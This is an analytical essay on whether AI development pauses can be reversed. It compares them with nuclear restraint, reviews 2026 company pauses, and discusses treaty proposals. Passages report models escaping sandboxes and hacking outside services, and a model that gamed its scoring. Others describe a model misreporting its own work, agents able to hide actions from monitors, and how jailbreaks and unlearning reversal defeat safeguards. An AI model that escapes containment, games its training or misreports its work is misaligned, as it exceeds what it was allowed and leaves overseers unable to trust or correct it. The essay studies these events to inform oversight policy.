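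Reinforcement learning also needs training environments, the simulated computer systems or workplaces in which the model attempts its tasks. The developer can switch an environment off and on at will, unless it must first rebuild the environment with better security. Outsiders can also withdraw data. For example, a court might forbid a developer to use a collection of books, and licensing or assembling a replacement might take months. But a model already trained on the books keeps what it learned from them.

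A company can stop publishing its methods, but it cannot recall a paper or erase what former employees know. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes two historical studies of nuclear secrecy. Katja Grace found that the physicist Leo Szilard had limited or ambiguous success when he urged colleagues to keep early fission research secret. Toby Ord found that Soviet spies defeated the Manhattan Project's security, and he expects important AI ideas to leak at a similar rate even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos.

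A company can reassign staff quickly. In the month before it launched a new model, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Rebuilding a team that has left would take much longer, and the company might not get the same people back. When Barnwell's owners dismissed their engineers, the United States lost some of its ability to reprocess nuclear fuel, because no other American company was running a commercial plant. AI researchers, however, can join a rival, so a company that dismisses them may weaken itself without reducing what the industry can do.

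### Chips and data centres

The owner of a data centre can switch it off, and a government can order the shutdown or block the export of chips. Restarting idle chips should take days at most if the owner has maintained the building and its power supply. A company that pauses training can also use the chips to run existing models for paying customers, so it may earn money from the equipment it would need to resume. Barnwell had no such income while it waited for a licence. The chips, however, lose value as manufacturers bring out better ones.

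Replacing lost hardware is much harder because few companies can supply it. According to *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers, the Taiwanese firm TSMC dominates the production of the most advanced chips using machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML, and the American firm Nvidia dominates chip design. A country cut off from these suppliers would probably need years to replace them. But the commentary also cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, so a government may be unable to cut a country off completely.

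### Customers' access

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it cut off every customer's access to both models.

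Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days later. Anthropic had the weights throughout, so the delay had little to do with restarting the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way round the model's safeguards, and the government had learned of it. Anthropic spent the time reviewing the evidence with officials and training a better classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. The new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests, so customers got back a slightly different product.

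Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic initially restored it only for some American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a "fragile truce", which suggests that customers could not be sure of keeping access.

After a developer withdraws access to a model, customers keep the answers they have already received. Anyone who used the model to find a software flaw still knows about the flaw. A competitor that has collected many of the model's answers can still use them to train its own model, a technique called distillation.

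### Withholding part of a model

A developer can also use selective withholding, offering most of a model's abilities to everyone and restricting the rest to approved users. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it kept the model's strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had concluded that Astra, with the right tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. It planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

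That month Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which it described as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards", according to Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Anyone could use Fable 5.1, whose safeguards blocked some high-risk work in cybersecurity and science. TechSpot reports that Anthropic reserved Mythos 5.1 for approved organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

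The restricted abilities remain in the weights in both cases. The companies train the model to refuse some requests and use classifiers to stop others. They can relax these safeguards for one customer and keep them for everyone else, so they can restore a withheld function gradually and withdraw it again if something goes wrong. These safeguards are easier to adjust than any of the nuclear restraints in the earlier cases.

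The safeguards are imperfect, though. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The classifiers would still have checked the requests that Astra did not refuse, so 8.5 per cent is not the failure rate of the whole system. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It blocks many requests that are probably harmless to leave a margin for error, which inconveniences honest users.

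Users may not know that a company is withholding a capability. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic explaining that it limited Fable 5's help with some kinds of frontier AI development by making the answers less effective without telling the user. Someone who gets a poor answer under such a system cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or the company has held it back. To confirm that a company was withholding a capability, an inspector would need to see the company's settings as well as the model's answers.

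### Removing knowledge from the weights

Classifiers offer no protection once someone else has the weights, because that person can run the model without the classifiers. Refusal training stays in the weights, but AISI says that people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past these refusals without reversing the training, by repeating the request a few times.

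Researchers have therefore tried to remove dangerous knowledge itself through unlearning, which means training a finished model further so that it can no longer use that knowledge. This often suppresses the knowledge without erasing it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading unlearning methods could be undone within just 16 steps of further training.

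Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start works better. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data and trained fairly small models from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated skills. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Filtering is probably harder for cybersecurity, because a model that can repair software flaws has to be able to recognise them.

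A third method is to make a model unlearn the knowledge and then train a fresh model to imitate it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that one version of this was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. At present, developers seem to have to choose between removal that takes little computation but is easy for others to undo, and durable removal that takes nearly as much computation as training a new model.

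Removing a capability, even durably, restrains only the people who have the altered model. A developer can publish a filtered model and keep an unfiltered one, which protects against misuse by the public but leaves the developer's own capability intact. This would not reassure a rival government that is worried about the developer.

### What rivals and open models still offer

When one company withdraws a model, its customers can switch to other models. Anthropic repeated the tests that had alarmed the government about Fable 5 and found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws. Fable 5 had shown how to exploit only one of those flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is correct, the 19-day withdrawal kept almost none of the disputed capability from attackers.

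Open models limit a withdrawal even if every major company takes part. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch combined many tests into a single score and counted an open model as matching an earlier closed one if the closed model was not significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the average gap rises to six months. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not always release their best models.

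Open models trail closed models by a similar gap in hacking skill. AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October. AISI warned that its result does not show whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

A company that withdraws a model for several months can recover it intact but may lose its lead. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150.0. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 the following April. If OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-5 at launch and restored it eight and a half months later, it would have returned behind a model that anyone could download. Open developers might have progressed more slowly in that case, though, because they can learn from a rival's model while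 it is on sale.

Training a model of a given quality also gets cheaper as methods improve, though estimates of the rate vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. If nothing else changed, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $100 million in a little over two years at the central estimate. The range implies anywhere from about a year and a half to almost four years.

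In Epoch AI's data, the rate at which the compute needed for a given capability falls depends heavily on which models we compare. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months after GPT-4, scored higher with less than a sixth of the estimated training compute, which also implies that the compute needed halves every eight months. But Kimi K2.5, released less than six months after GPT-5, scored within two points of it with about an eleventh of the compute. That implies a halving in less than two months, which is hard to attribute to better methods alone. Epoch labels its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative, and Kimi's developer, Moonshot, may have gained from distillation or from focusing on public tests.

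### How well does the nuclear comparison hold?

A commentary in AI Frontiers raises three objections to using nuclear nonproliferation as a model for AI. First, AI is useful almost everywhere, while the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is the bomb. Second, AI has no input that suppliers can withhold as they can plutonium or enriched uranium. Third, even a crude nuclear weapon changes a country's standing, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. The commentary argues that better models include the international bodies that set standards for aviation and telecommunications.

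The third objection is convincing about bombs but weaker about fuel plants. Iran's enrichment capacity grew gradually, and negotiators measured it in months of breakout time. The second objection is partly right. The commentary contrasts technical knowledge, which people can copy without limit, with scarce nuclear materials. Nuclear knowledge also spreads, as A. Q. Khan's stolen centrifuge designs showed, but Pakistan still had to build the centrifuges and find uranium. Someone who steals a model's weights only needs hardware to run them.

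The comparison therefore works better for some layers than for others:

| AI layer | Nearest nuclear counterpart | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | None | Anyone can copy them at almost no cost |
| Stored weights | Warheads in reserve | Similar speed of return, but inspectors can count warheads |
| Deleted weights | Destroyed pits | Both need remaking, but a hidden copy of the weights would replace them at once |
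| Interrupted training run | Reactor under seal | Close; the owner can restart either quickly |
| Environments and data | Uranium ore | Weak; training does not use up data |
| Methods and know-how | Centrifuge designs | Close; both leak |
| Staff | Reprocessing engineers | Partial; AI staff can easily join a rival |
| Chips and data centres | Enrichment plants | Closest on scarcity, but chips have many ordinary uses |
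| Customers' access | Reactor fuel supply | Partial; a supplier can stop either, but AI access can return the same day |

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI and found that few of the ways they use that history require the two technologies to be alike. Some writers borrow concepts such as deterrence, some look for mistakes to avoid, and others cite the bold plans of the 1940s to show that governments have considered radical measures before. Hatz argues that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful. This is a reasonable defence, but the review left out works that discuss the comparison without examining a nuclear case closely, so Hatz was likely to find the comparison valuable. Citing the Acheson-Lilienthal plan may make a similar proposal for AI sound more respectable, but nobody tried the plan, so it is not evidence that such a proposal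 would work.

Several of the works Hatz reviewed focus on chips because chips are physical and few companies make them. Mauricio Baker argues that governments could verify compliance with an AI treaty about as well as they have with nuclear treaties, if they focus on hardware and prepare the methods in time. Girish Sastry and colleagues also favour controlling hardware, but note that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. They add that a developer could undermine such controls by publishing its model's weights.

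Physics limits how little fissile material a bomb can use, so controls on that material remain useful for decades. Controls on chips also become less useful over a long restraint because the hardware needed for a given AI capability keeps shrinking. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year.

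## What did AI companies pause in 2026, and how did they restart?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their work in 2026, even though a company that pauses alone can lose its lead within months as rivals and open models catch up. Most of the work resumed within weeks, and each company decided for itself when it was ready to resume.

### OpenAI's summer pauses

On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that it had paused a limited internal deployment of a new model that could keep working towards one objective for a long time. Earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed computer environment where a developer lets a model act. OpenAI said the new model often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

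Larger pauses followed an incident that month in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then reviewed each type of work separately, so some work resumed quickly and some had to wait for changes.

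On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, which it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety rules. All work on Astra then needed the strictest security. Some of it already met that standard, but much had to stop until staff could move it to better-protected systems. Staff first moved work on safety and on alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend.

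On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained smaller models to see how they behaved, much like the small trial in the worked example. It restarted the large run on 28 August, once its new requirements were in place, but still held back some smaller experiments. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the finding that had stopped much of the work on it.

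Since the restart, the models OpenAI monitors have needed more computation to run. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

OpenAI also decided for itself whether it had done enough. On 1 September it said it believed that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. Part of its evidence came from tests in which a model could attack decoy targets instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did.

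### Eleven days in September

About three weeks after the large run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, then resumed both 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The requirements OpenAI had considered good enough in August had therefore left a gap. After the Hugging Face incident, the company had cut many of its research systems' internet connections but kept some for purposes such as logging and authentication. During the September pause, it had teams of its own AI agents look for ways out. They found weaknesses in almost every service it had kept, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports. OpenAI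 fixed the weaknesses before restarting. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. This delay matters if a company hopes others will respond to its restraint. A rival that had slowed down because of OpenAI's pause could have continued to hold back for three weeks after training resumed.

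OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, using stored copies of web pages instead. It intends to continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that it did not say what those safeguards would be. President Ford's condition for resuming reprocessing was just as vague. Unlike Ford, however, OpenAI can both improve the safeguards and decide when they are sufficient.

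### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI also cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and worse at asking permission before going ahead with tasks, sometimes turning to outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said the September training pause did not involve this model.

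Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised Astra for staying within its authorised scope. The next version of Astra was worse at this, so good test results for one model are weak evidence about its successor. A company that restarts training because its current model behaves well may need to make that case again for each new model.

OpenAI hopes to keep the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) and train it further for later versions of GPT-6. If that works, the company will have lost one round of reinforcement learning but not the earlier, more general training. The Wall Street Journal described OpenAI as "scrapping" the release, while OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes holding back such models when the company needs more time. Both descriptions fit, since customers may never get GPT-6.1 Astra but could get a later model built on the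 same base.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the decision was in the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. He is probably right. Customers do not want an assistant that misreports its own work, so a company with no interest in public safety might have made the same choice.

### Anthropic's pauses

On 30 July Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during outside tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

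Both kinds of evaluation were running again by 31 August. Anthropic had asked outside testers to commit to new practices, such as sealing their test systems from the internet by default, telling the model explicitly what it may not touch, and monitoring each run live. Most reinforcement learning had also resumed, with a new classifier to detect escape attempts. Some environments were still waiting for human review or a better version of the classifier.

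Anthropic had made less visible pauses earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview, which had begun to game its scoring procedure, and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month while engineers rebuilt the system behind them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for faults, and staff had to fix and re-certify each one before it could return to training. Reviewers still sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left faulty environments in use.

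Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring and stopped developing most new product features. Each team had to meet "strict exit criteria" before it could go back, and most had done so by early summer. These criteria are closer to a proper relaxation condition than most of the conditions in the summer pauses, because Anthropic set them before anyone was due to return. But Anthropic's account does not list the criteria, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they were.

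Anthropic then delayed a larger piece of work, the pretraining of its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict data. On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed it from November to January 2027. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company wanted time to protect its model weights better and improve alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The company was moving more than 100 further employees to safety work, and it had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

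| What stopped | Stated reason | Length | Condition for restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Hugging Face incident and Astra's cyber abilities | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Stronger security and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
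| Astra work below the new security standard | Possible Critical cyber ability, found 7 August | Varied | Move to better-protected systems |
| OpenAI's training and internal use of frontier models | A model's unauthorised internet access | 11 days, to 1 October | Tests, repairs and better monitoring |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Dishonesty and exceeding its scope | Release cancelled | Further training of the base model for a successor |
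| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations | Unauthorised access to real systems | Running again by 31 August | New practices for testers |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | The same | Several weeks, longer for some | New classifier, or review by a person |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | A higher safety standard, no incident | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Better security for weights and better alignment |

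In every case the company that paused also decides, or decided, whether it has met the condition.

### Safety cases as a condition for restarting

Three days before it ended the September pause, OpenAI proposed a more formal way of making that decision. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a detailed, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators in aviation and nuclear power already write them. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because each new level of ability can bring surprises.

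Its guidelines list some of what a safety case should cover. Developers should fix training tasks that reward cheating, track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set the levels of recognition that would block further training. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do and use monitoring that can pause a run automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's use inside the company or by customers.

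A safety case would make a restart easier to assess, because the company has to write down its reasons and others can check them for mistakes. How much this helps depends largely on who does the checking. Barnwell's owners had to satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could refuse them a licence regardless of their own view of the plant. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them, but both belong to the organisation that wants to restart.

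On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks, reported the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. The review shows that outsiders can find faults a company has missed, although these reviewers had no power to stop OpenAI from training while it fixed them.

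### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities. Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Its new policy relies more on published goals, and its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out some of these under security, safeguards, alignment and policy.

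The change is a good example of time inconsistency. The pledge was easy to make in 2023, when Anthropic did not expect to need it soon, but looked much harder to keep once strong rivals were close behind. Nobody outside the company could penalize it for withdrawing the pledge. The new condition also makes a pause least likely when competition is closest, which is when developers are most tempted to neglect safety.

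Transformer, a publication about AI policy, headlined its report on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". Both companies paused within six months, so the headline was wrong as a forecast, though it was partly right about promises. Anthropic's pause in August showed other developers that it was willing to pause, but they no longer had its word that it would do so again.

### Pacing instead of pausing

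By the end of August, some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that called for more coordination on the speed of AI development. Anthropic supported a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate. It argued that a company can choose safety over speed by itself, but that preventing a race requires governments and companies to act together.

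In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that industry and democratic governments regulate the pace together, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman promised OpenAI would match it.

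These "embedded evaluators" would have access similar to an employee's. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* compares the arrangement to banking supervision. The evaluators could check whether a company had really stopped a run and whether it had met its own conditions before restarting. The pilot review at OpenAI is a modest start. Anthropic said in August that it planned to have METR independently review its incidents. By the end of November, Amodei wanted a law requiring every frontier company to accept such evaluators.

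Amodei (2026) makes that proposal in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI. He thinks that stopping AI development is neither practical nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then get ahead. But he accepts that self-regulation is not enough, since one careless company could endanger everyone. He wants regulators to be able to block both training and release if a model passes certain thresholds of ability without matching safety, though he does not propose figures for those thresholds.

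Amodei also wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to develop its successor. Safety work would be exempt, and an agency could extend the period. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Unlike the other pauses, this one has a definite end and applies whether or not anything has gone wrong.

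A few hours after the second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. They want common standards that require a company to show it has adequate safeguards each time its models are about to pass an agreed level of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores come from its own code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

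Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a joint standards body for early 2027. It might settle some of these questions, but if the companies ran it, they would still be judging one another.

### How much did the pauses cost?

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a rough sense of scale, Epoch AI estimates that the average gap between the best closed and open models is four months. Six weeks is about a third of that gap, and OpenAI's 11 days are about a tenth. These fractions overstate the loss, because both companies continued some research and kept the improvements they made in the meantime.

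OpenAI says its pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other developers applied comparable standards. The disadvantage was real, but a company whose models have just broken out of its own systems has selfish reasons to stop and repair them. By Fearon's test, the August and September pauses are therefore weak signals of restraint. Anthropic's November delay is a stronger signal because no incident forced it. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, argued that Anthropic gave up even more by moving many researchers from improving models to safety.

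But only Anthropic knew when it would otherwise have started, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the delay was voluntary. Anthropic was also in a comfortable position. In September, thezvi thought Claude Opus 5.5 gave the company a clear lead. He suggested that it respond to OpenAI's cancelled release by withholding its own stronger models until the end of the year, or until OpenAI brought out a major upgrade or another developer caught up, if either happened sooner. This would have been a recoverable restraint with an end date and a condition for ending it early that outsiders could check, which none of the company pauses had.

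Amodei hopes that good practices will spread by example. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) objects that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards more powerful AI, while its safety standards remain "woefully inadequate". Both effects could be real. Recruitment may spread practices that employees like, but it is less likely to spread a long pause that makes a company lose its lead.

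Anthropic presents the delay and its other voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. It may postpone training again in January if its safeguards are not ready, and it will decide for itself whether they are. None of the pauses that had ended by December lasted long enough for staff to leave, chips to become outdated or investors to withdraw. The quick restarts are therefore weak evidence of what a company could recover after a pause of several years.

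## How could governments agree to an AI pause that can end?

Each company that paused in 2026 decided for itself when to restart. Governments that agreed to pause together would each want a say in when the others resumed. They would have to agree on what to stop, how to check compliance and what would end the pause. Existing proposals are much more detailed on the first two than on the third.

### What would stop

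The fullest draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, could lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The upper limit is low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much. People could still use existing models, but nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility.

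The draft would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, because better methods would let developers do more within the same limit.

Scher and colleagues considered a stricter plan, in which states would destroy their chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke such an agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to stop it. They chose to leave the chips in place, mainly so that people could keep the benefits of existing models, and they accept that this shortens breakout time. It also makes the pause easier to reverse, since the data centres would still be running when it ended.

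*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "pause button" for large training runs. Some of the controls would be built into hardware, such as caps on calculation and chips that need a licence to operate, though much of this hardware is not ready. A registry would track chips from factory to user, and governments would control exports and production. Authorities could quickly lift a pause enforced through licences by issuing the ones they had withheld.

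Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the limit regularly. If a new model matched an older one's test scores with less computation, the panel could lower the limit to compensate.

Neither limit measures how close a cheater would be to building a dangerous system. A proposal published online in September 2026, shortly before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, tries to solve this by borrowing the idea of breakout time from the Iran agreement. Governments would set the limit so that a skilled, well-funded team starting from the permitted models would need two to three years to build a dangerous one, defined as a model that can improve itself without human help or enable an attack with biological weapons. The goal is at least one year in practice, and the target is longer because any estimate could be badly wrong.

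Governments could trade one limit against another, as with Iran's centrifuges and uranium. Allowing a stronger model with a given number of chips might leave the same breakout time as allowing a weaker model with twice as many chips.

The target would be hard to reach, though. The author believes that developers are one to two years from a self-improving system at the present pace, and that open models are six to eight months behind the best closed ones. If governments destroyed all the leading closed models, a developer starting from the open ones would be 18 to 32 months away. This range only partly overlaps with the target of 24 to 36 months, so governments would probably have to take away chips as well. Destroying the weights would also make the pause more like dismantlement, and deletion is very hard to prove.

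The estimate would be much less reliable than the one for Iran. Inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium and count its centrifuges, but nobody has agreed on a unit for measuring the distance between two AI models. Developers may also cover that distance faster near the end, because each model helps them build the next.

### Could anyone check?

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods for checking a ban on research and describes undeclared data centres as the hardest problem. Small experiments need little hardware. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s, or their equivalent, for about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The MIRI draft would let anyone keep 16 unmonitored, so inspectors who watched only chips could miss much of the banned research.

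Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting secret research later, when it needed large-scale tests. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would want to test its methods on a big cluster. If all the big clusters were monitored, inspectors could review the training code there for unfamiliar methods. This would not catch a government with a large secret data centre.

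Much of the checking would therefore focus on people. Scher thinks the researchers who matter number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Interviews, ordinary intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers are ready to use, and the American financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. But most methods for checking what a chip is doing need more development. Scher guesses that criminalising the research would cut the effort put into it to 1 to 10 per cent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

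This approach would be less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves, because a secret project would then need chips but no staff who might reveal it. Scher also warns that governments could misuse some of these methods for political repression.

Under the MIRI draft, a country would have to open a suspected site to inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the agreement's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus. Unless the drafters add an exception, either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country has no right to refuse a short-notice inspection, but Scher notes that no country has ever requested one.

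### Conditions for ending a pause

The MIRI draft has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might last for decades. They suggest lifting it once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored AI project.

The first of these conditions may be hard to meet during a pause. Scher and colleagues expect the toughest alignment problems to appear only in more advanced models, which nobody would be allowed to build. Similarly, Hanemann argued that people may have to develop some land to learn what they need to know.

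Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, instead sets fixed dates for the pause to start (2035) and end (2040). Fixed dates are easy to check, but they would let development restart even if no one had made AI safer.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked for precedents in eight earlier agreements, on subjects from battleships to the climate. None states criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly set out how one country can leave if the treaty has not achieved its purpose.

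Finke therefore proposes four tests for a relaxation condition, assuming an agreement between China and the NATO countries to cap training compute:

- Accuracy: the condition should be met only if the risk has really fallen. It has to withstand companies that want to satisfy it on paper, and opponents of AI who want to stop anyone satisfying it.
- Verifiability: everyone should be able to tell whether it has been met, from evidence that all the parties trust.
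- Sovereignty: each state should keep a plausible way out if it changes its mind about the risks.
- Precedent: states will have more confidence in a condition that has worked in an earlier treaty.

He ranks accuracy highest, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and grades seven options:

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
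| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No harmful incidents involving AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| One shared worldwide AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A set end date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions to be written later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

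Some of these grades look generous. Finke rates the absence of incidents as highly verifiable, but he also says it can be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an incident on purpose. A few years without incidents under a limit would also be weak evidence about what would happen without one.

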